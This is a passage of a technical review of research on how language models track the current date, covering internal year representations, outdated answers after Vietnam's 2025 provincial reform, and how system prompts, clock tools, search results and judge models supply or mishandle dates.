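So learning to answer questions makes the stated year consistent, and the years in the examples largely determine which year the model states. A developer who adds recent web pages to pre-training but reuses old example answers may therefore end up with a model that knows about recent events but states an old year.

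### What happens inside the model

Each layer of a language model computes a new list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked in OLMo2-7B for the part of the activations that determines the tense of the next verb. They ran the model on the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960, there", and recorded its activations. Then they ran it on another, such as "In 2040, there", and replaced a small part of the activations with the corresponding part from the 1960 run. If the model now continues with "was", that part carries information that matters for tense.

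The researchers needed to change the activations along only one direction, meaning one particular weighted sum of them, at the last token of the year. This worked from layer 4 to layer 22 of the model's 32 layers. When they used a random direction instead, the prediction was right in 14% of cases, which is how often the two sentences call for the same tense.

The early part of the mechanism seems to register roughly how large a four-digit number is, whether or not the number is a year. The researchers also took the direction from sums such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is", in which 1789 is not a year. Transplanting it into a sentence about a year still produced the expected tense in over 90% of cases in several early layers, but the effect disappeared in later layers.

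They found no comparable mechanism for the stated year. They switched off parts of the model, five layers at a time, and measured how much the stated decade changed for four wordings, such as "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The parts that mattered differed between wordings. The most influential position was often the first token, even when that token had nothing to do with time. When they applied the same technique to verb tense, it consistently identified the year in the sentence as influential.

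A model with a single idea of the present could also produce this difference. The tense test gives the model a year, while the direct question requires it to produce one. Even a program that stored a single date would use different steps to display it than to compare another date with it. A better test is to change one of the two years and see whether the other changes too.

### Three attempts to change the year

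The researchers tried this on OLMo2-1B using three methods, with target years between 1900 and 2250. The first put "The current year is [target year]" in the system prompt, much as providers supply the date in practice. The second was the fine-tuning on shifted years. The third was weight editing, which changes a small part of the weights to alter a particular association. They made separate edits for the stated year and for the link between years and tenses. The table gives the results for two of the targets.

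| Method | Stated year, target 1988 | Tense year, target 1988 | Stated year, target 2058 | Tense year, target 2058 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1988 | 2022 | 2058 | 2030 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988 | 2020 | 2058 | 2050 |
| Editing the stated year | 1988 | 2023 | 2058 | 2022 |
| Editing the tenses | 2023 | 1988 | 2023 | 2060 |

When a version of the model fine-tuned with a dated system prompt was given a system prompt, its stated year matched the target for 94.6% of the 351 target years, and its associative year matched for 1.7% (six years). Without a dated prompt in fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. The associative year stayed in the range 2019 to 2030 whatever the prompt.

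Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the associative year to the target in only one of eight runs, when the target was 2029. The associative year came within one year of the target for 2041 and within eight years for 2058. But it stayed at 2020 when the target was 1988, 2005 or 2008, and was 2022 when the target was 2223. Perhaps pre-training had already supplied too many past-tense sentences about years like 2005 and 2015 for a little fine-tuning to outweigh, but hardly any about 2045. A 200-year shift would fail for a different reason. It turns recent years into years after 2200, so the shifted text hardly mentions the next few decades.

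Weight edits aimed at the tenses brought the associative year within six years of the target in all eight cases, and exactly to it in five, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the stated year hit every target and left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. This is the strongest evidence that the two years are separate, since each can shift by decades while the other barely changes.

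Because OLMo2-1B is very small, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the prompting test on nine Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion weights.

Qwen3.5-27B did best on verb tense, with an associative year that matched the target in 53.3% of cases. No other model got above 40%. Qwen3.5-27B and two other Qwen models stated the right year every time, but the associative years of those other two matched in only about 1% of cases. Larger models did not do consistently better. Gemma 3 4B reversed the usual pattern by scoring higher on tense (39.9%) than on the stated year (23.1%).

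These percentages count only exact matches, over target years from 1900 to 2250. In ordinary use, a model only has to shift its assumed year forward by a year or two, and the overall score doesn't show how well prompting does that. The result for Qwen3.5-27B also suggests that the associative year is not fixed in every model. The strongest current models are closed and much larger, and they may behave differently.

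### Is the associative year a belief about now?

The evidence doesn't support treating the associative year as what a model "really" believes and the stated year as something it has learned to say. A table of word counts, which has no beliefs about the present, also has an associative year, and for the second stage of OLMo2's training that year is about the same as the model's.

If a model treats 2023 as the present, its choice of tense should reflect that after named events as well as after years. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this using 29 events in place of years, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in 2026, after the models' training text ends, so a model that treated 2023 as the present and had learned the date of the games should have used the future tense. The four versions of OLMo2 they tested preferred the past tense for every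 event. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because small models may not have learned the dates and because "During" followed by a famous event usually introduces an account of something that has already happened.

They also asked for the most recent winner or holder of 18 titles and offices. A model that took the year to be 2023 should name the people and places that were current in that year. The base models did so for only 4% of the prompts, and gave a real but older answer for 81%. Their answers did not point to any one year. But outdated answers can have other causes, so this result does not rule out a belief about the date either.

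The prompting results are stronger evidence. When the system prompt gave the year as 2041, OLMo2-1B output 2041 as the year but used verb tenses that fit 2024. If either year were a de nunc belief, it would probably influence the other. At least for the small models, the associative year is better described as a learned rule about which tense goes with which year than as a belief about the present. The rule affects what a model writes and holds across many wordings.

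Price and colleagues reported in 2024 that models' internal states separate past events from future ones. This could mean that a model places events before or after some present, or only that its internal states separate events covered in its training data from events that aren't. The training data covers almost no events after the cutoff, so the two distinctions are hard to tell apart.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, give some reason to take the simpler explanation seriously. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another, replacing real people's names with made-up ones so that the model could not draw on pre-training. Using the model's activations, a simple classifier could then tell names in the first set from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, including names it had not seen before. When they trained the model on an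 old set again, that set moved to the most recent position. The direction in the activations that separates familiar names from completely new ones also put the six sets in the order of training.

A model can carry a trace of how recently it learned something, and this trace seems closely related to whether the thing appeared in its training data at all. But the order in which a model learns about events need not match the order in which they happened. Developers usually mix documents from different years together, so a model may be trained on text about 2023 before text about 1990.

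## Why do models give outdated answers when they know the newer ones?

When a language model names a former prime minister as the current one, its training text may not have covered the change, or the model may have learned both names and still answer with the older one. The wrong answer looks the same in either case. If the model never learned of the change, it needs new information from a search engine or further training, but if it knows both names, a better question may be enough.

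The temporal default is a model's tendency to answer an undated question with the older of two facts it knows. Researchers detect it by asking the same question twice, once plainly and once with a hint about time. If the model responds to the hint with the newer fact, and the hint didn't reveal that fact, the model already knew it.

### A reform that changed thousands of facts on one day

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) applied this test to Vietnam's administrative reform. On 1 July 2025 the country went from 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards and communes with 3,321. The date is exact, and official tables show what became of every old unit, so nobody has to judge which answer is right. Many earlier tests collected unrelated changes, such as a footballer's move to a new club. Here, thousands of changes follow from a single event, and a model that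 has learned of the event ought to revise all the facts it affects.

The reform left eleven provinces unchanged, and each of the 23 merged provinces kept the name of one of its predecessors. Addresses in 34 of the 63 old provinces therefore still have the right province name, and the researchers used these as controls. A model that assigned every address to a neighbouring province whenever the date was recent might do well on the changed addresses but would fail on the controls.

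Seven small models gave outdated answers because they had not learned of the reform. They answered 73–91% of questions correctly when neither the ward nor the province had changed, but only 0–1% when both had. In the latter case, 88–95% of their answers would have been correct before the reform.

For the main test, the researchers asked 67 models about old addresses in provinces that had since been merged into one with a different name. They counted a model as knowing the reform if it gave only the new province for at least half of these addresses when the question mentioned the reorganisation. Twenty models passed. The true number may be higher, because the researchers excluded three runs with too many empty answers, and two of those would otherwise have passed.

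A model can default to the old province in an address despite knowing the new one, and yet not know the new ward. Claude Opus 5.5 named the successor of every absorbed province without any hint, but it named the new ward in only 65% of cases even when the question mentioned the reform. DeepSeek's model and three others knew the new province for 68–84% of addresses but the new ward for at most 4%.

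### One address, three questions

Hòa Hiệp commune used to belong to Xuyên Mộc district in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province, but the area is now in Ho Chi Minh City. Phan and Nguyen asked models questions in Vietnamese about changes like this, with three versions of each question that differed only in how they began.

| Version | Question | Typical answer from a model that knows the reform |
|---|---|---|
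| Undated | Which province is Hòa Hiệp commune, Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu in? | Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu |
| Dated | As of [a recent month and year], which province … ? | Ho Chi Minh City |
| Reform named | After the 2025 reorganisation, which province … ? | Ho Chi Minh City |

On the undated version, 14 of the 20 models gave the new province alone for at most 11% of addresses. The other six did so for between 24% and 55%. The highest of these, Meta's Muse-Glimmer, had the advantage of an input template that adds today's date. The models did far better with a hint. Six reached 100% when the question began with a date, and eight when it named the reform.

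Some of the remaining answers still mention the change. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone for only 2% of addresses, but 86% of its answers included the new province, usually after the old one. A person reading an answer that lists the old province first would learn about the reform, but software that takes the first province it finds would record the wrong one.

A date is a fairer hint than the name of the reform because it doesn't reveal that anything has changed. When the question named the reform, MiniMax-M3, which had failed the knowledge test, went from 0% to 43%, probably by guessing a likely merger partner. With only a date, it and two other models that had reacted in the same way stayed between 1% and 8%. But a date can fail to bring out knowledge that a model has. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the new province for 20% of addresses with a date and for 78% with the reform named.

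Some models overreact to the hints. On control addresses, where the old name is still correct, neither hint changed the results for GPT-6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and the larger Claude models by more than 3 points. But Moonshot's Kimi-K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 lost 18 to 21 points because they moved wards to a neighbouring province. Part of their apparent success on changed addresses may come from the same tendency.

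The undated question mentions a district and a province that no longer exist, so a model might reasonably take it to be about the old map. Phan and Nguyen first removed the province from the question. Nineteen of the 20 models still gave the new province alone for at most 11% of addresses, so they were recalling the old province and not just copying it. They then asked about wards by their post-reform names, with no district, and looked at 120 names that had also existed before the reform. DeepSeek still gave only the old province for 82% of these and Haiku 5.5 for 49%, but Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first for 85–93%.

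The objection therefore holds for some models, such as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which seem to treat a question with an old address as one about the old map. That reading is defensible, though it doesn't help someone trying to send a parcel. DeepSeek and Haiku 5.5, however, often answer from the old map when nothing in the question points to it.

### Where the date goes

Most chatbots that receive the date get it in the system prompt, not in the user's question. Phan and Nguyen compared these two positions in an analysis they designed after seeing their first results. They used 80 addresses without the province name and ran each setting once. When they repeated some of their other tests, the overall rates varied by up to 10 points, so small differences between the two positions mean little.

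The table gives the share of answers that named only the old province. Reasoning is text that a model writes for itself before it answers.

| Where the model gets the date | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78–100% | 78–100% |
| System prompt ("Today is …") | 68–100% for ten of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3, 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| Question ("As of …") | 10–86% for seven of eight models, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% for seven of eight models, 31% for Muse-Glimmer |
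| Earlier turn or tool result | 69–99% | 29% for GPT-6-Luna, told to call a clock tool |

With reasoning off, most models answered from a map that had been out of date for over a year, even with today's date in the system prompt. Using a dated question instead cut GPT-6's share of old answers by 74 points. The two conditions differ in both wording and position, so the researchers also swapped the positions. "Today is …" worked better in the question than in the system prompt for six of eight models, by 14 to 76 points. An "as of" instruction in the system prompt helped only three models and made one worse. Position therefore matters more than wording for most of these models. In another test with reasoning off, on 300 addresses, the dated question again worked better than today's date in the system prompt for all six models.

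A clock tool helped little unless the model had a reason to use it. With reasoning off and no instruction to call the tool, five of six models never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions but still gave the old province every time. The models that Su and colleagues tested called their clock reliably, but their user wanted to plan an evening around an appointment, whereas a request for a province doesn't suggest that the date matters.

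Reasoning helps a model apply a date it already has, but it does not reliably lead the model to check whether its answer is outdated. When the researchers turned reasoning on, Haiku 5.5 rose from 20% to 94% on questions that gave a date. On questions without one, Sonnet 5.5 fell from 51% to 9%, partly because it often named both the old and new provinces, with the old one first.

Phan and Nguyen also had DeepSeek rewrite each question to include the date before another model answered it. All six models they tried then gave fewer outdated answers. But DeepSeek wrote the old province into 7 of the 80 questions as if it were a fact, and accuracy on the control addresses dropped by 8 to 12 points.

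### Office holders, cloud services and disease outbreaks

The default also appears outside Vietnam and place names. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied 8,746 handovers of posts such as head of state, chief executive and head coach. They compared the probabilities that four small base models gave to the old and new holders' names, without asking the models to write an answer. A name's score is the average log-probability of its tokens after the question, which is the negative logarithm of its perplexity, so a higher score means a more probable name.

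A handover counts as a conflict if the older name scores higher on the plain question but the newer name scores higher on a dated one. To exclude changes a model never learned, the researchers kept only handovers where the newer name scored at least −3 on the dated question, or a typical probability of about 5% per token. Of these, 4.1% were conflicts for the smallest model and up to 10.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

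Those rates can't be compared directly with the higher Vietnamese results because the two studies measure different things. Hossain and colleagues count conflicts among all handovers a model appears to know, including those where it already scores the newer name higher. Over the whole collection, every model scored the older name higher in about 53–54% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B had 596 conflicts, only about one in eight of the cases where it scored the older name higher. In the rest, the model either didn't know the newer name well enough or scored the older one higher even with a date.

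A short date at the start of the question restored the newer name in 61–81% of the conflicts. This rate partly reflects how the cases were selected, because a case was included only if a dated question had already favoured the newer name. An instruction to give the current, most up-to-date fact worked in only 15–42% of the same cases. The models also did not reliably write the newer name when generating text freely, so the study is better evidence about what they have stored than about what a user would see.

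*When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) introduces evolveQA, a benchmark that moves away from questions about famous people and places. Its questions come from announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and from World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. One question asks how many of Amazon's cloud regions support a search service called Kendra. The answer has been 4, 5 and 7 at different times. For each of 12 models, the researchers set the correct answer to the latest one before that model's training cutoff, so no model had to know about a later change.

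Of the models' free-form answers, 12–51% were correct and 23–55% were outdated. When a model gave an outdated answer, it chose the current one in a multiple-choice version of the question in 32% of cases for disease outbreaks, 41% for Microsoft's services and 45% for Amazon's. Some of these choices must be lucky guesses, so the figures overstate how often the models knew the current answer.

Giving models a "current date" changed their accuracy on evolveQA by less than 5 points in either direction. This is a poor test of whether dates help, since Nakshatri and colleagues chose a random date before each model's training cutoff. Specifying which product and feature the question was about, with no date, raised accuracy by up to 11 points. For obscure technical facts, part of the difficulty seems to be recalling the right fact at all. The models also did badly on facts that had never changed,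 drawn from the same sources. GPT-5-mini correctly answered only 55% of the questions about such facts for Amazon's services.

WikiRecentChanges, a benchmark by Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), pairs about 2,400 facts that changed in 2025 with a similar number that did not. Phan and Nguyen report that a prefix giving today's date and the model's cutoff mostly produced small gains on this benchmark. A date can only help a model recall newer facts it has learned, so gains will be small where it hasn't learned them.

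Researchers had noticed the default before these benchmarks existed. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tried to remove it from LLaMa2, an older Meta model. They built a set of questions whose answers change over time. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) lists the set as having 20,000 questions covering 2000 to 2023. Fine-tuning the model to answer as of 2021 or 2022 made it more accurate for those years, even with no date in the prompt, and worked better than prompting alone. So training can shift the default. The models always did better with 2021 as the target than with 2022, and the researchers suspected that the training text contained less about the later year.

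### Why does the older fact win?

The simplest explanation is that older facts appear more often in the training text. People wrote about Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province for decades and have had little time to write that it no longer exists. Cheng and colleagues found that new web crawls are full of old pages, which makes the imbalance worse.

Frequency can explain the effect of a date too, if the model treats an undated question as one that might come from any period. With t for the period, the probability of an answer a to a question q is

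P(a | q) = Σₜ P(t | q) P(a | q, t).

Suppose, for illustration, that a model knows both maps perfectly but 80% of the text resembling the question comes from before the reform. The model then gives the old province a probability of 80% and the new one 20%. Phan and Nguyen set most models to give their most probable answer, so such a model would name the old province every time. A post-reform date in the question shifts nearly all the probability to the new province, and the model names that instead. An old address has the opposite effect because it is a sign of older text. This picture of a language model is simplified, but it shows how a modest imbalance in the corpus could lead a model to give the old answer almost every time.

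Some measurements are consistent with the idea that models give the older name because it appears more often in their training text. Hossain and colleagues found that conflicts in the three larger models were most common for handovers in 2020 and 2021, which is late enough for the newer name to be scarce in that text. They could also flip 18–31% of conflicts by pushing the model's activations in a random direction, so the older name's lead must often be small. A direct test would require counting how often each fact appears in a training corpus, which neither they nor Phan and Nguyen did.

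Not knowing the present date doesn't fully explain the outdated answers, because stating today's date in the system prompt usually doesn't correct them. The effect of the Vietnamese word for "currently" is further evidence. Putting this word at the start of a question worked as well as putting a date there for Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which then put the new province first in 92–100% of answers. A meaningless opening phrase had almost no effect on the same questions. Unless Anthropic's servers had added a date that the researchers could not see, these models only needed to be told that the question was about the present to answer from the latest map they knew.

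The date can still affect the answer. When the system prompt gave the date as 1 January 2025, Opus 5.5 switched to the old map even for addresses on which it had mostly mentioned the new province. Muse-Glimmer behaved similarly when the researchers changed the date in its template. Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may set the present, while one in the question sets the period the question is about. A model can accept the present date without drawing any conclusion about that period. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar split between stated year and verb tense.

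A third explanation, from Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre's *The Future of Facts* (2026), is that models can often recognise a correct answer before they can produce it. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to state the earlier facts declined faster than their ability to confirm them.

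The same gap appears in large commercial models. When asked for the final score of a basketball game from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time, but it accepted the correct score in 80% of cases and rejected a wrong one in 88%. Final scores don't change, so the gap can arise even without a conflict between old and new answers.

This probably explains part of the evolveQA results, in which models failed to produce a current answer but then chose it from a list. It cannot explain the main Vietnamese result, because the models write the new province's name without a list when the question includes a date.

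Davidson and colleagues changed a fact by replacing the old answer with a new one in all the training sentences and continuing training. The models soon stated only the new answer, the reverse of the temporal default, but they still confirmed the old one. The new sentences contained no indication that the old answer had stopped being true. Such a model could pass a multiple-choice test of the new fact and still accept the old one if a user suggested it.

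Their result also counts against the idea that models give an old answer because they learned it first. In the experiment, the old answer disappeared from the training text when the fact changed, and the models stopped giving it. In a real corpus, the old answer remains in thousands of unrevised pages, which developers mix with newer ones. The frequency explanation predicts that models would default to the old answer less as the share of newer text grew. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with different proportions of old and new sentences.

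## How do system prompts, clocks and search tell a model the date, and where do they fail?

A chatbot that gives today's date correctly has usually copied it from its system prompt. A program reads the date from a server's clock, writes it in a form such as "5 December 2026", and inserts it into the text the model receives. The model processes the date like any other text and still has to apply it to the question. This step can fail even when the date is correct, as it often did in Phan and Nguyen's tests.

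### Who writes the date

The 9 November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an English prompt under an Indonesian title, has a placeholder for the current date and time in its passage about the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic instructs Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would if talking to someone from the date in the placeholder. This gives the model the two dates it needs to work out how old its knowledge is. For questions about matters such as current office holders, Claude is to give its latest information, warn that it may be outdated and suggest a web search.

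With open models, the date can come from the chat template, a short piece of code that joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies into one text, in the format the model learned in training. Some templates, including Muse-Glimmer's, also insert today's date, so someone who runs such a model may be supplying a date without knowing it.

The same model, such as Claude, can have the date in its developer's app but not through the API, because the app adds text containing the date to the prompt. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026), however, found that GPT-5.1 still knew the date when its system prompt was left empty, because OpenAI's servers add one that the programmer can't see. On Google's forum, a developer started a thread called *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*. Other users, one of whom had just tested it, replied that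 it does not, but Google did not answer.

A programmer can check whether a model is being given the date by asking for it without supplying one. It is better to ask on two different days, since a model can be right once by luck. Reading the published prompts is not enough, because Anthropic publishes only one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

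### What a written date leaves out

A date in a prompt is correct when the software inserts it, but it doesn't update on its own. If an app writes the date only at the start of a conversation, a user who begins on Friday evening and returns on Monday will be talking to a model that still has Friday's date. The app could refresh the date with every message or timestamp each one, but any "tomorrow" in the model's Friday replies would still mean Saturday.

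The date also depends on the time zone. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, used questions in Chinese to test agents, meaning models that search the web in several steps. One question gave 28 October 2025 as the date of a basketball game between Portland and the Los Angeles Lakers, but a statistics page that the agent found gave 27 October. Both dates are probably right, since an evening game in Los Angeles takes place the next day in China. The experiment's system prompt gave the time to the second but no time zone.

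Even when a model has the exact date and time, it may still have to work out the weekday. At 18:30 on Monday 12 January 2026, another agent had to find the latest result of a lottery with draws on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Sundays. In its reasoning, the agent first called the day a Monday and then a Sunday, and concluded that the latest draw was still to come that evening. It reported the numbers from 8 January, although there had been a draw on the 11th. A user in the Gemini thread says several models gave wrong weekdays for a list of dates. Including the weekday in the prompt would spare the model from working it out for today's date, but not for other dates.

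The most important thing a date leaves out is the news. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the prompt for Claude 4.6 had a section stating that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. He says the model would otherwise deny that Trump was president. Anthropic dropped the section for Claude 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extends to January 2026. The date alone could not replace that section, because a model can infer from a date in 2025 that a new presidential term has begun, but not who the president is.

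The prompt for Claude Opus 5 has a similar notice about Anthropic's own products. On 12 June 2026 the company suspended access to two of its models to comply with American export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Opus 5's knowledge ends in May, so Anthropic added these events by hand, with a warning that "things may have developed since this notice". A program can update the date, but somebody has to decide which events to include and rewrite the text when they change. Between the versions of 30 October and 9 November, for instance, Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in the list of its newest models.

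### Irrelevant dates change answers

A model reads the date as text, so the date can affect its answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put each date of 2024 into the system prompts of nine open models, changing nothing else. They used six standard tests, covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics, programming and translation, and checked that none of the multiple-choice questions depended on the date. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between a model's scores on its best and worst dates.

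| Task | Average of nine models | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (three tests) | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 4.8 | 7.3 |

The 6.1 and 14.4 figures both come from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On MMLU, one of the multiple-choice tests, changing the date from 26 to 27 June changed the rank of each of the top five models.

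These differences are large partly because they are between the best and worst days of a year. If a score varied at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best and worst of 365 days would typically be about six points apart, while two days picked at random would differ by about one. The tests are also short. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a difference of 7.3 points is 12 problems.

The researchers found no consistent pattern in how the date affected the multiple-choice results. If the models were reasoning about the date, one would expect some dates to produce better scores than others. A later date might make a model more cautious, for example, and its scores would then fall over the year. The median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02. When the researchers compared one model's scores on two tests, or two models' scores on one test, a date moved both scores in the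 same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would give.

A few combinations of model and test did show a trend, with correlations ranging from −0.40 to 0.53. But neighbouring dates share most of their characters, so the wording could also produce a trend. A further test also points to wording, since Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU varied as much across six phrasings of the system prompt as across the dates of the year, with a standard deviation of 0.78% of the average in both cases. Changing the order of the answer options had nearly the same effect.

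A change of date can affect a long answer more than a short one, because it slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few words, and every later word depends on those before it. Llama 3.1 8B's scores varied more with the date when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. The date also affected GPT-5.1, whose accuracy varied by up to 4 points over one week in December 2025, although repeating a test on the same day always gave the same score.

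Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend that anyone running a benchmark either remove the date or keep it constant and report it. This is sensible for benchmarks, but a model needs the date to tell a user whether a shop is open today. Their experiment compares different dates with one another, so it doesn't show that a model does worse with a date than without one.

### Clocks

A clock tool supplies the time at the moment of the call, so the model doesn't have to rely on an old date in the prompt. But the model must first recognise that it needs the time, which Phan and Nguyen's models seldom did. The returned time also doesn't update, so an agent that checks it at the start of a six-hour task will have the wrong time by the end unless it checks again.

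Code can read the clock every time it runs. To get correct answers to questions whose answers change daily, Zhou and colleagues had a model write short programs that extract the answer from a website. Each program had to read the computer's clock instead of using a fixed date. One program looks up the next day's performances at China's National Centre for the Performing Arts. On 31 October 2025 it reported none, and on 1 November it listed three.

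The program's text stayed the same, but its answer changed because the clock was one of its inputs. This is the reverse of the case in which a model receives the same question in March and in November. A model that writes such a program only has to identify that the question depends on the date, because the code can look up the date and weekday and do the arithmetic.

### Search results have dates of their own

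A web search can supply news that the date alone doesn't, but words like "today" and "this month" on the pages it returns refer to when those pages were written. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, RT-QA, tests whether agents can distinguish those times from the present. It has 320 questions on subjects such as weather, sport and share prices, most with a phrase like "in the past three days". The system prompt gives the current time and tells the agent to convert such phrases into calendar dates before it searches. The researchers ran eight models on six days in January 2026. The best model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, was right 46.5% of the time.

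Some questions require the agent to look up a past event first. On 14 January 2026, one agent was asked to find the exhibitions starting "this month" at the museum in the city where an institute had opened on 28 October 2025. It worked out that the city was Shenzhen, but then decided to look for exhibitions starting in October 2025. It mistook the event's date for the present date, although its instructions contained the correct one.

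In a harder version of the question, the agent had to work out the October date from another event. This time it noted that it was January 2026 and searched for the right month. Similarly, seven of the eight models scored worst on questions with one such extra step and better on questions with two or more. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harder questions force a model to plan, and that planning keeps it from confusing the dates.

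Their experiment to confirm this doesn't support it well. They added a warning to prioritize the current time over any dates found in the search. Accuracy on the one-step questions rose from 33.0% to 40.2% over five days without the warning, and was 40.4% five days later with it. Accuracy on the harder questions was 37.3% with the warning, lower than on either of the earlier days. Scores on this benchmark vary a great deal from day to day because both the answers and the search results change; DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, went from 30.1% to 41.6% overnight.

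Agents do make the error of adopting a past date, but poor searching is the main reason for the low scores. When the researchers classified more than 7,000 failed attempts, they attributed 45% to poor searching, such as relying on the summaries in the search results without opening the page. They attributed another 20% to errors about time, such as searching for an exact date and missing pages that expressed it in relative terms.

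Some search tools also report when they collected a page, which doesn't show when the page was last changed. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia article and asked about a particular day. In one case, the question was about 16 July 2025. The August 2024 version had the ice hockey player Jordan Harris at the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the July 2025 version had him at the Boston Bruins. Each version came with its true revision date and a collection date of either 16 or 17 July. The researchers changed only which version had which collection date.

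The collection date should make no difference, since the newer version is the right one to use either way. But when the older version's collection date matched the question, the accuracy of five open models fell by 38 to 51 points, and they mostly gave the older answer. Telling the models not to choose by collection date hardly helped. The effect was much smaller when both collection dates were months after the day in the question, so the models seem to have been matching equal or close dates without regard to what each date meant.

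The strongest models did not make this mistake. On 128 of the articles, swapping the dates changed the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by at most 2.3 points. They weren't relying on memory, because without the articles they could answer only 7–22% of the questions. Reasoning may partly explain why they did better. Turning on reasoning in the open model Qwen3.5-35B cut its drop in accuracy from 30 points to 11, but another open reasoning model, Nemotron-3-Nano, still lost 52 points.

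### Documents that are no longer in force

A search may also return an outdated document, such as a safety standard that a newer one has replaced. Some companies use a second model, called a judge, to check an answer before the user sees it. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges detect when an answer cites a replaced document. They used 48 pairs of internet standards, each consisting of an older document and the newer one that replaced it. They gave the judge a question, such as which document specified a protocol on a given date, along with an answer citing one of the documents and the titles, dates and summaries of both. They removed any sentence that mentioned the replacement.

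The four judges each caught between 31 and 46 of the 48 outdated citations using only the texts. When the question asked about a day before the replacement, the older document was the correct citation, and the judges almost always accepted it.

In practice, a judge often also has a register of which documents have replaced which. With a correct register, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the outdated citations. Real registers have gaps, so Shah and colleagues deleted half the replacements from theirs, leaving the old document listed as "in force" in 24 cases. The table shows how many of these 24 each judge caught.

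| Judge | Texts only | Register: "in force" | Register: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete register than with no register. The label "in force" was true when somebody entered it, but the judges accepted it as currently true despite having evidence that it had expired. Using the wording "no replacement recorded", which is literally true, helped little.

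When warned that the register might omit replacements, three of the judges recovered most of the catches they had lost. But the warning also brought back false alarms about older documents that a newer one had amended but not replaced. GPT-5.5 raised none of these false alarms with the incomplete register and eight when the warning was added, the same number as without a register. So the warning seems to have made the judges ignore the register rather than weigh it against the texts.

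The texts may also have contained little evidence of replacement. All the amended documents that the judges wrongly flagged had almost the same title as the newer document, so the judges may partly have treated close resemblance as a sign of replacement. All four models are now at least a generation old, and the researchers tested only one kind of document.

### Telling a model that its knowledge ends earlier

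A prompt can also instruct a model to ignore what it learned about recent years. Researchers want this when they test forecasting, because a model trained on text about 2015 share prices can't show that it would have predicted them unless it can set that information aside. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models "your memory ends on December 31" of a chosen year and that they must assume they had never learned anything later.

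The test used three sets of questions. The first asks about facts that changed, such as who the American president is when the model's memory ends in 2022. The second asks what words meant at a given time, such as "TikTok" in about 2010. In the third, a later event affects the answer but does not appear in the question. For example, a model whose memory ends in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after its memory ends.

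When instructed to ignore knowledge from after a given date, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B succeeded on about 82.5% of the changed facts, 70% of the words whose meanings had changed, and 19% of the questions that didn't mention the later event affecting the answer. The score for words is generous, because a definition counted as a success if it moved even slightly closer to the older meaning. The instruction doesn't remove the later knowledge from the weights. When a question is about a fact that changed, the model can recognise the newer answer as the one to avoid. But the question about the Olympics doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model can still give "2021" as the most probable answer.

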